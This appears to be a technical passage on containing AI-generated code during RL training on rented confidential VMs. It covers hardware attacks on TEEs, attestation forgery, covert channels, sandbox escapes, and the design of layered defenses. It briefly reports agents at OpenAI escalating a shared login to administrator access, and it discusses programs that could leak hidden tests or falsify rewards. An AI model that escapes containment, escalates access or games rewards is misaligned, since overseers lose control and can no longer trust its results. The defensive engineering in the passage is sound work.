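### Earlier two-way sandboxes

Two-way sandboxes are older than confidential VMs. Intel's SGX protects an *enclave*, a region of memory inside an otherwise ordinary application. Ryoan (Hunt, Zhu et al., 2017) put a sandbox inside each enclave so that a service could process a user's data without keeping or leaking it. Data could move only along a fixed route, and Ryoan reset every sandbox after each request. AccTEE (Goltzsche, Nieke et al., 2019) combined an enclave with WebAssembly and kept an attested record of the computing a customer used. A similar record could help a worker's owner prove how much work the machine had done.

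Work on enclaves also showed why the host needs protection from code it can't inspect. In *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that an enclave can read and write its host application's memory, while the application can't look inside the enclave. Their prototype, SGXCapsule, limits the enclave to a shared area of that memory and checks where the application resumes after the enclave exits. It added less than 4% to running times. A VM gives the host more control from the start, because the hypervisor decides which memory the guest can reach.

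### Omega: several levels of trust in one VM

Bodea and colleagues built Omega for AI agents that use private data on cloud machines. It places many agents inside one confidential VM, so it doesn't have to boot a VM for each agent, and AMD's limit of roughly 500 confidential VMs per machine doesn't cap the number of agents.

SEV-SNP allows up to four privilege levels within a VM, and software at a higher level can block software at a lower level from chosen pages of memory. Omega puts a small monitor at the highest level, the software that manages agents at the next, and the agents below that. An agent has no direct network access. It sends each request for a tool or another agent to the management software, which checks the request against a policy and records it in a log.

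In RL, a grader could run at a higher level than the programs it tests, and the processor would protect the grader's memory. The programs would share a level, so the barrier between sibling rollouts would depend on Omega's management software, which runs on Linux. A flaw there could expose all the rollouts.

Omega started an agent in roughly a tenth of a second, about 181 times faster than starting a new confidential VM. In a test with idle agents, it used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential VMs. On web tasks, each turn took 36% longer than with ordinary containers, partly because Omega also protected the GPU that ran the model. That protection, which 2cVM doesn't provide, could matter to a developer who wants to generate text on rented machines without exposing the model's weights.

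Omega's prototype did not include the separation into privilege levels, which is the design's main internal barrier. Bodea and colleagues measured the system without it and estimated from a separate test that switching levels would add very little time. Their results support sharing one VM for speed, but they don't cover the barrier itself.

### IOValve: limits enforced by a separate device

A program without a network connection may still be able to send information out through a *covert channel*. If it fills the machine's memory channels with requests, it delays network traffic, and an observer can read a message in the delays. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) found that heavy memory use by one program increased the delay of ordinary network transfers by 44%.

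IOValve enforces the network limits on a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and memory. The sandbox is the entire rented machine, and the card is its only connection to the outside. The card encrypts the traffic and sends packets of equal size at fixed intervals, adding dummy data when the machine has nothing to send. Because the outgoing data waits in the card's own memory, the same heavy memory use raised the delay only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

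Fine-tuning the Llama 3 language models took 2.1–4.1% longer with IOValve. Its regular traffic suits batch work. In the example, each machine runs 3,840 tests per step, and the results would fit in 480 bytes at one bit each. Agents that exchange many short messages with a distant model would slow down more, because IOValve adds substantial delay to each message.

Like OpenAI's rebuilt network controls, IOValve puts the limits where a program that takes over its sandbox can't change them. But it protects only confidentiality, so it doesn't guarantee that the worker ran the right program or reported the right reward. Lee and colleagues also trust the cloud company's hardware and physical security. Someone who owned the machine could bypass IOValve by installing a second network card, so it suits rented machines from an established provider much better than volunteers' machines.

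### Refusals, leaks and trust in AMD

Neither SEV-SNP nor 2cVM prevents denial of service. The host's owner can still stop the VM, delay it or block its connection. Hiding the rewards makes it harder for the owner to drop results selectively, but timing may still reveal the rewards. For example, if the grader stops at the first failed test, bad programs may finish sooner. Running every test and returning all the results together would hide some of this difference.

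**Side channels.** AMD says its hardware doesn't specifically prevent attacks through the processor's caches. An owner may also identify the code inside a VM from its memory-access patterns and performance counters. A program that cooperates with the owner can leak much more by varying its timing or memory use. In the arrangement with a separate grader, such a program could reveal the test inputs but not the expected answers. Cooperation is most likely when the worker's owner supplies the program, so the developer has another reason to generate the programs on its own machines.

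**Permitted outputs.** 2cVM controls who receives an output but not what it contains, so a hospital's records could leave inside a result that looks harmless. Thijsman and colleagues propose adding components that filter outputs. Such leaks matter less in RL, because the developer receives the results and already has the tests. But if the developer also trains on a program's printed output, the program could print the hidden test inputs and reveal them to later versions of the model. Returning only passes and failures would prevent this.

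AMD designs the processor, signs its security firmware and certifies the keys behind every attestation report. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes two types of signing key, one derived from secrets in the chip and another obtained from an AMD service. Both require trusting AMD. The developer can reject a machine whose firmware has a known flaw, but can't recall tests sent before anyone discovered the flaw.

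Most volunteers' home computers can't provide SEV-SNP's guarantees. AMD offers SEV-SNP on its EPYC server processors, and the major cloud companies rent machines that support it. Even on these servers, AMD's threat model excludes attacks on the connection between processor and memory while the VM runs, and the server's owner has physical access to that connection.

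## TEE.fail: what the owner of the hardware can still do

A confidential VM hides a program from the host's software, but the server's owner can also open the case. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat a server's memory protection using physical access and equipment costing $50 to $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to prevent such attacks.

The attacks affect *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), the general name for hardware-protected areas such as enclaves and confidential VMs. TEE technologies include AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's SGX and Intel's TDX, which, like SEV-SNP, protects whole virtual machines.

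### Three attacks on the connection to memory

Each attack uses an *interposer*, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. These server processors encrypt the data passing through it deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer can see when a value repeats and may eventually infer a secret from the pattern without breaking the encryption. Two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, work this way.

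The third, Battering RAM, interferes with memory as well as reading it. Its designers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say their interposer can corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. SEV-SNP's table of page owners is supposed to prevent replay, but the processor checks that table before the data reaches the interposer.

| Attack | Protection affected | Cost of equipment | Guarantees lost |
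|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory; trust in AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Secrecy of memory; trust in Intel's attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of memory; trust in Intel's attestation |

TEE.fail extended the problem to current servers, which use the newer DDR5 memory. All three attacks need physical access to the machine. TEE.fail and Battering RAM also need control of its system software, which an owner already has.

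*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, whereas its own setup is within a hobbyist's budget. The attacks are also quick. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

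### Why a forged attestation is worse than one leaked secret

Extracting an attestation key is worse for the developer than reading one set of hidden tests out of memory, because the key lets the owner obtain every later set too.

A developer normally sends the tests only after checking a report signed by the hardware. With the key, the owner can forge that report, listing the measurement of the developer's own VM image, the latest firmware, and a public key whose private half the owner holds. The report passes every check, so the developer encrypts the tests for a machine that may have no protection. The owner can then read the tests, run the programs in any way, and sign false rewards.

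One stolen Intel key can sign reports for any number of machines. Updates don't prevent the theft, because Chuang and colleagues took their keys from machines with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". According to the Ritual survey, they also forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at that level.

A forged report can also expose other people's secrets. The WireTap team used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private computation, and received a secret seed from the network. SecurityWeek reports that the team could decrypt contract data across the network in its attacks on Secret and a similar network, Phala. A developer who gave all sixteen rented machines the same decryption key would run a similar risk.

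On AMD machines, Battering RAM can falsify SEV-SNP attestation, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. TEE.fail took signing keys from an encryption library running inside an AMD confidential VM, despite a newer AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it did not extract AMD's attestation key. In RL, a stolen signing key could be enough to fake rewards. If the grader signs its results with a key in the VM's memory, an owner who obtained that key could sign a false pass while the machine's attestation remained genuine.

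### Are GPUs affected?

A machine that generates text keeps the model's weights in GPU memory. Chutes, a company that offers confidential GPU computing, points out that some services attest only the CPU and leave the GPU unprotected, so whoever controls the host can read the weights. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to the GPU, which provides its own attestation.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the affected companies. Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own, then ran the work without any TEE protection, but they do not describe extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU.

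This was possible because they could already forge the CPU's attestation. A GPU's report can show that a genuine, protected GPU exists somewhere, but the developer relies on trusted software on the CPU to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. If the CPU's report is false, the owner could be running any software there, and could show the developer a report from one GPU while loading the weights onto another.

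### "Out of scope"

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In an earlier statement on the other two attacks, Intel said its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and does not protect integrity or prevent replay when the attacker has physical access. Intel did not plan to assign a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw.

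AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) responds to a report from the Battering RAM researchers and their colleagues, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to TEE.fail. In both, AMD says that the attack is outside SEV-SNP's threat model and that the company plans no mitigations.

The companies had stated these limits in advance. In June 2025, before any of the three attacks became public, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concluded from the companies' threat models that users must trust the place where a confidential VM runs. Whether "out of scope" is an adequate answer therefore depends on where the VM runs.

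In a large cloud data center, it is reasonable to rely on physical security against this attack. An attacker would have to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, attach it to the right server, and retrieve the data without anyone noticing. An insider might manage it, but the confidential VM still protects against the more ordinary threat of an administrator working remotely.

A malicious cloud host can also attack through software. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack in which the host uses the motherboard's firmware to read a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation. The attack needs no interposer, and AMD's threat model already treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD can't dismiss it as out of scope.

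The safety of a **rented server** depends on who can physically reach it. A server from an established hosting company may be nearly as safe as one in a large cloud, while one from an online marketplace may be in the seller's office. The Ritual survey notes that a TDX attestation from a server at the hosting company OVH looks the same as one from an attacker's garage, so the developer needs other evidence of where the machine is.

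The protection doesn't apply to a machine in a volunteer's home, because the owner has privacy, unlimited time and control of all the software. A developer should assume that a volunteer can read everything on the machine.

### Companies that promise protection from the owner

Many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. Chuang and colleagues say that such projects often dismissed physical attacks as something only a well-equipped laboratory could do. That argument no longer holds, because the TEE.fail attack costs under $1,000.

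On the day TEE.fail became public, Phala (2025), which rents out confidential computing, told customers that they "remain fully protected" but acknowledged that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. Both statements can be true if Phala knows that its machines are in secure buildings, but then customers are relying on Phala and its hosting companies as well as the hardware.

After TEE.fail, users have to trust someone's claim about who has physical access to the server. Chutes argues that asking users to trust the company's word would defeat the purpose of a TEE. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* acknowledges the need for trust more directly and bases its assurances on facilities with biometric locks and armed guards.

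According to the Ritual survey, every network that published a response to the attacks either already required more than a valid attestation report to join or added such a requirement.

### No repair for existing processors

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update. The older version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, because its encrypted output changed with every write. Intel gave up that property on servers to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

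Some of Intel's newer server processors have an integrity mode that can help against attacks like Battering RAM, but it wouldn't stop an attack that only reads memory, as TEE.fail does.

In December 2025, AMD released mitigations for a different attack that needs physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that attack outside its threat model. AMD therefore probably refuses to address the interposer attacks both because they are outside its threat model and because they are hard to fix.

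### Proving who has the machine

Since developers can't fix the hardware, the main response has been to check who controls it. Each of these processors has a unique identifier. In Sakurai's scheme, an organization signs a certificate for the identifier of every machine in its care. The developer checks a machine's attestation as usual, then checks that its identifier matches one of those certificates.

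This works even against an attacker with a stolen attestation key. The manufacturer's certificate links the key to the chip it came from, so a report forged with a key from someone's home server carries the identifier of a chip that the organization never certified. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. It doesn't help if the attacker gets the key from a certified machine, because the forged reports would then match until the organization revoked that machine's certificate.

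Other checks use the same idea but cover fewer machines. AMD can issue a cloud provider its own signing key, which ties a report to that provider. Intel has designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the owner signs a statement that it owns a particular machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposed a format for these statements in July, and Intel has released a first tool for extracting the identifiers. Flashbots reports that Google now has a public registry where anyone can check whether a TDX machine belongs to Google.

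Two further approaches don't rely only on the owner's signature. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links a confidential VM's report to evidence from a separate security component on the same machine, which makes it harder to combine reports from different computers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance is building a public registry of machines and their locations. Several members must approve each entry, according to zkVerify (2025). At the time of the Ritual survey, only the first level of this system was operating, in which people check machines in person, and the registry had no public search.

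A commenter on the survey asked whether all this means that TEEs don't work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that an operator can vouch for the physical security that attestation doesn't cover. That is a fair answer for a company renting servers, since the company still doesn't have to trust every administrator who can log in to them. It doesn't help a project that wants to use anonymous volunteers, because nobody can vouch for the physical security of their homes.

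Some networks now restrict who may join. The WireTap paper recommended requiring permission before a machine becomes a trusted node. Secret Network admits machines in Microsoft's cloud automatically, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are, but other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote.

### Keeping valuable secrets off the machine

The Ritual survey distinguishes secrecy from correctness. Adding more operators makes it easier to check a result but harder to keep a secret.

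Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. If sixteen machines hold the same hidden tests, the chance that at least one owner could leak them is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. With 1,000 machines it is over 99.9%. Extra machines do help the developer catch false results. If three machines run the same program and the developer compares the results, a false result goes undetected only if all three owners are dishonest and agree on it. The chance of that is at most one in a million. However, one person who secretly owns all three machines could get a false result past this comparison.

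The way a developer distributes tasks therefore affects how much a dishonest owner can learn. In the example, sixteen machines share 256 tasks. If all sixteen programs for a task run on the same machine, each owner sees the hidden tests for only 16 tasks. If the developer spreads each task's programs across all the machines, every owner sees the tests for all 256.

Comparing results between machines requires giving the same tests to more owners. Re-running a sample on the developer's own computers avoids this and doesn't depend on anyone's TEE.

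A developer should keep credentials, private repositories and unpublished model weights off volunteers' machines. Those machines suit projects like INTELLECT-2, where the developer publishes its material anyway.

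## Combining the layers on a rented worker

Combining these defenses makes most sense on a server in an established data center, where guards and locks reduce the risk of the physical attacks that software can't stop. In the design below, the developer's own machines generate the 4,096 programs and sixteen rented machines run them, so no outsider chooses the code that the model trains on.

### The design, from the inside out

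Each rented machine runs one large confidential VM. Inside it, every program gets its own gVisor sandbox, with up to 256 running at a time.

| Layer | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged process with limits on memory, time and files | Runaway programs and changes to shared files | Kernel flaws that any user can reach |
| gVisor sandbox | Direct attacks on the VM's Linux kernel | Flaws in gVisor; side channels between sandboxes |
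| Network rules outside the sandbox | Internet access, even after an escape | Misuse of permitted connections |
| Confidential VM | Access to its memory through the host's software | Physical attacks, side channels and shutdowns |
| Attestation | An ordinary VM presented as a confidential one | Forged reports; flaws in the attested software |
| Grading on the developer's machines | Altered tests and stolen answers | Weak tests; false outputs from a compromised worker |
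| Audit of a random sample | Frequent false results | Rare false results and all leaks |
| Deletion | Leftovers that affect the next program | Anything already copied elsewhere |

The sandbox has no network. A small helper in the VM copies in each program with its test inputs and copies out what the program prints. The provider's cloud firewall lets the whole VM connect only to the developer's server. Code that escaped gVisor and took over the VM couldn't change that firewall. The provider could change it, but would gain little because the VM encrypts its traffic. The permitted connection could still become a way out, as OpenAI's package server did. The developer's server should therefore accept only results of a fixed format and size, and each VM should have its own login.

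The expected answers stay on the developer's machines, where a grader compares them with the outputs. Even if each of the 61,440 test runs printed 10 KB, the outputs would total only about 600 MB per step, or 0.4 MB a second. Comparing outputs doesn't work for tests that call a repository's functions directly, so those tests need a fresh confidential VM for grading.

Attestation has to cover gVisor as well as the VM. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* describes an attestation report that covers only the VM's initial boot state, so the developer also needs measured boot.

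The worker deletes each sandbox after its program finishes, but the VM would normally last much longer, so a program that escaped gVisor could stay there and falsify later results. Restarting all sixteen VMs between steps would limit the damage to one step. Bodea and colleagues measured a boot time of 18 seconds, which would be about 1.2% of a 25-minute step. Boot time grows with memory, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, so a VM big enough to hold 256 sandboxes could take longer. Google's TDX machines also shut down more slowly than ordinary ones.

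### Can a confidential VM contain microVMs?

A microVM would give each program a real Linux kernel, but running one inside a confidential VM requires nested virtualization. The large clouds mostly don't offer nested virtualization on confidential VMs.

AWS has allowed nested VMs on some of its ordinary virtual machines since February 2026, according to AWS re:Post. But none of the machine types listed in AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* supports SEV-SNP. Google Cloud rules out nesting on all its AMD machine types except N4D, and offers SEV-SNP only on N2D. Its rules don't mention Intel TDX, so a developer would have to test whether nesting works with it. Microsoft lists nested virtualization as unsupported on a recent TDX series and on a newer SEV-SNP series.

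Microsoft has also offered the reverse arrangement, in which the inner VM is the confidential one. Its *DCas_cc_v5 and DCads_cc_v5-series (Preview)* describes machines that support nesting and refers to nested confidential VMs. A Microsoft patch for Linux does something similar but leaves the outer VM open to the host.

Researchers have built the missing combination. Takiguchi and Kourai (2026), in *Nested SEV*, ran confidential inner VMs inside a confidential outer VM. Earlier systems that protected both levels allowed only one inner VM, while theirs supports several. It has two modes:

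- **Separate keys.** Each inner VM has its own encryption key, so neither the provider nor the hypervisor in the outer VM can read its memory.
- **Shared key.** The inner VMs use the outer VM's key. The provider still can't read them, but the hypervisor in the outer VM can.

Sharing a key seems to suit a developer who controls the outer VM and distrusts only the provider. However, an inner VM that cooperated with the provider's hypervisor could access all of the outer VM's memory, including that of the other inner VMs. Takiguchi and Kourai exclude this attack because they assume that an inner VM doesn't trust the provider. That assumption is reasonable for a customer's own software, but not for code that nobody has read. Separate keys are safer for RL, and they also let the hardware attest each inner VM.

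The average slowdown ranged from 0.9% to 30%, depending on the mode, the hypervisor and the version of AMD's protection. With SEV-SNP, separate keys and KVM, building the Linux kernel took 5.8% longer than in a single confidential VM, but starting an inner VM took much longer. Each inner VM in the tests had 8 GB of memory, so the results don't show how 256 small ones would perform on one machine.

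This system needs a modified version of KVM on the provider's host, so a developer can't set it up just by installing software on a rented VM. Takiguchi and Kourai leave Intel TDX to future work. TDX's own nesting feature, TD partitioning, also prevents the host from detecting when an inner VM hands control to the hypervisor above it.

For now, gVisor is the most practical inner layer for ordinary Linux programs, since its usual method needs no virtualization hardware. WebAssembly doesn't need that hardware either, but it has less ready-to-use software. Enarx, an open-source system that ran WebAssembly under SGX and SEV, has had little maintenance since the company behind it closed in 2023. Thijsman and colleagues consider it impractical to deploy today, and their own 2cVM is a research prototype.

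### Kata and Confidential Containers

Kubernetes schedules containers in groups called *pods*, and normally all the pods on a machine share its kernel. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in a lightweight VM with its own kernel. kvant.cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) describes a variant that runs each pod in a confidential VM.

The *Design Overview* of Confidential Containers, a related project, places the pod and its helper processes inside the protected VM. It places the hypervisor, the other pods and the software that controls the cluster outside, and treats them as untrusted. The project chose to protect the pod, rather than a single container or a whole worker machine, to balance the amount of trusted code against how much the containers can share.

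The project can also avoid nested virtualization by using *peer pods*. Confidential Containers explains that the worker machine requests a separate confidential VM for the pod from the cloud provider, so the worker can be an ordinary VM. Red Hat describes this arrangement on Microsoft's cloud. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* explains that a pod receives secrets, such as the key to an encrypted container image, only after their owner has checked the pod's attestation evidence.

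Containers within a pod share a kernel, so a pod with 256 programs would need gVisor inside it. A program alone in its pod already has a VM to itself. The grader still shouldn't be in that pod, because a program that took over the VM's kernel could change the grader.

Whether each program should get its own confidential VM depends partly on how long it runs. Rollouts in LEGO-RL averaged about 920 seconds, so an 18-second boot would add 2% to the running time. If a short program finished all its tests in 12 seconds, it would need its VM for 30 seconds, and booting would take 60% of that time.

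Waiting for a VM to become available can take even longer. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, Bodea and colleagues found that giving each agent its own confidential VM instead of a container doubled the median scheduling delay to 1.8 seconds. The 99th-percentile delay was 38 seconds, more than 22 times as long as with containers.

| Inner layer | Can a developer use it in a confidential VM now? | Best for |
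|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Yes | Many Linux programs in one VM |
| WebAssembly | Yes, but with less mature software | Small functions that don't need Linux tools |
| MicroVM | Not on the AWS and Microsoft machines described above, or on Google's SEV-SNP machines | Programs that need their own kernel, if a provider supports it |
| None, with one confidential VM per program | Yes | Long tasks that need their own kernel |

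### Machines that also hold the weights

This design keeps the model's weights on the developer's machines. A developer who also wants to generate text on rented machines needs confidential GPUs.

Google Cloud has offered a machine with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU since July 2025. It also supports confidential computing on its G4 machines, which have NVIDIA GPUs and are available in 36 zones, compared with three for the H100 machine. Neither kind can form a cluster, so the whole model has to fit on one machine. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so INTELLECT-2's 62 GB of weights would fit but leave little room for the working memory that generation needs. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each would need 200 GB and wouldn't fit.

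NVIDIA has published a reference architecture that combines its confidential GPUs with Kata and with Trustee, which Confidential Containers uses to check attestation and release secrets. One of its purposes is to protect a model on infrastructure the model's owner doesn't trust.

Even with a confidential GPU, the AI-written programs should run in a different confidential VM from the model. The encryption keeps out the host, but if they shared a VM, a program that escaped its sandbox would already be inside with the weights. Physical attacks like TEE.fail also put the weights at risk, and unlike leaked tests, which a developer can replace, leaked weights can't be recalled.

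### Why the layers need to fail independently

Suppose two layers each fail in one attack out of 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 attacks. Now suppose that a shared flaw also defeats both layers at once in one attack out of 1,000. The probability that both fail becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0011

or about once in 900 attacks. The shared flaw makes a double failure eleven times as likely, even though it is ten times rarer than the failure of a single layer.

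If all 4,096 programs in a step attacked the layers, the developer could expect both layers to fail against the same attack about once every two or three steps without the shared flaw, and four or five times in every step with it. A third layer with the same flaw would reduce the rate only from once in 909 attacks to once in 999. Fixing the flaw would reduce it to once in 10,000 with only the two existing layers.

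These rates are illustrative. Real attacks aren't independent of each other, because an exploit that works once will often work again.

A shared credential is a real example of a common cause. At OpenAI, many workloads used one login to access the same package server, and agents later turned that login into an administrator's login. In this design, the workers, graders and auditors need separate credentials.

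Several layers can also fail together if they depend on a **shared kernel**. If the firewall were inside the confidential VM, a program that took over the VM's kernel could disable both the firewall and the sandbox, so the design also uses the provider's firewall.

A **shared administrator** is harder to notice. Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* says that Microsoft can own or manage a customer's encryption keys for convenience. A developer who accepts relies on the same company to run the host and to hold the keys that protect the VM's disk from that host. Microsoft's attestation service also prevents a VM from starting if important protections are missing. This helps catch mistakes, but the developer should still check the hardware's report on its own machines.

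Audits also need to be independent of the worker. If the worker and the auditor start from the same altered software image, their results may match even though both are wrong. An auditor that builds its image separately and runs on the developer's hardware avoids this problem, and a forged attestation report can't affect it.

### Where should the code run?

Instead of using attested machines, the developer could run all the code on trusted machines and outsource only the text generation. The developer could also let anonymous machines run the code, then audit their results. In the table, the developer is assumed to generate the text except where noted.

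| | Trusted machines run the code; others generate text | Attested machines run the code | Anonymous machines run the code, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Hidden tests stay private; weights and prompts go out | Protected from remote administrators, but not from physical attacks | None for anything sent out |
| Integrity | Reliable rewards, but outsiders can poison or select the text | Signed results, as reliable as the attestation | Audits catch frequent cheating but can miss rare cheating |
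| Cost | Outsiders do the expensive work, and the developer pays for execution | Cloud prices, plus a possible fee and some slowdown | Cheap machines, plus repeated work |
| Throughput | Depends on sending out new weights and, for agents, on network delays | High, but on few machine types | Potentially very high, but less predictable |
| Suitable tasks | Short programs, with a published model | Long agent tasks with private repositories | Public tasks with results that are easy to reproduce |

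Running the short programs in the example takes relatively little compute. If each of the 61,440 test runs used one processor core for a second, they would keep about 41 cores busy throughout the step. One large server could handle this, so there is little reason to rent sixteen machines and protect the tests from the machines' owners.

Because generating the text is so expensive, outsourcing it saves the most money, but this gives outsiders the weights and a chance to submit poisoned programs that pass. Outsourcing therefore suits a developer who publishes the weights anyway and checks the text that comes back. A developer with private weights would need confidential GPUs.

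Long agent tasks make rented execution more useful. If each of the 4,096 rollouts lasted 920 seconds, as in LEGO-RL, about 2,500 sandboxes would have to run at all times to finish a step every 25 minutes. The smallest machine in one of Microsoft's TDX series has two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, so giving each running sandbox its own machine would take about 5,000 virtual processors and 20 TB of memory. Ten of the largest machines in that series could each run about 250 gVisor sandboxes, using 1,280 virtual processors and 5 TB of memory in total. Sandboxes are idle for most of an agent's rollout, so sharing a machine wastes much less. Separate VMs are worth the extra cost mainly when the tasks need their own kernel.

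AWS charges an extra 10% of the machine's standard hourly price for SEV-SNP on shared hardware. If the protection also makes the work take 3% longer, the total cost rises by about 13%. If the work takes 20% longer, the cost rises by 32%. The fee is the same for spot machines, which AWS sells at a discount but can take back at short notice. For a spot machine at 40% of the standard price, the fee adds 25% to the bill.

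AWS charges no SEV-SNP fee on a dedicated host, a physical server reserved for one customer. But the attestation report there carries the chip's own signature, so the developer needs another way to confirm that the chip is in AWS's data center. Availability may also be a problem because AWS offers SEV-SNP on shared hardware only in Ohio and Ireland, and Google doesn't let customers reserve SEV-SNP or TDX machines in advance.

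Anonymous machines are a poor choice for agent tasks even when the repository is public. The worker supplies the output of every command the agent runs, and the agent reads that output before deciding what to do next, so a dishonest owner could mislead it with false output. Regrading the final patch wouldn't reveal the tampering, and replaying the whole rollout would repeat most of the execution work.

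Audits work best on short programs that give the same result on every machine, but those are also the easiest for the developer to run without help. Anonymous execution therefore makes sense mainly for projects with published tasks, willing contributors and very few machines of their own.
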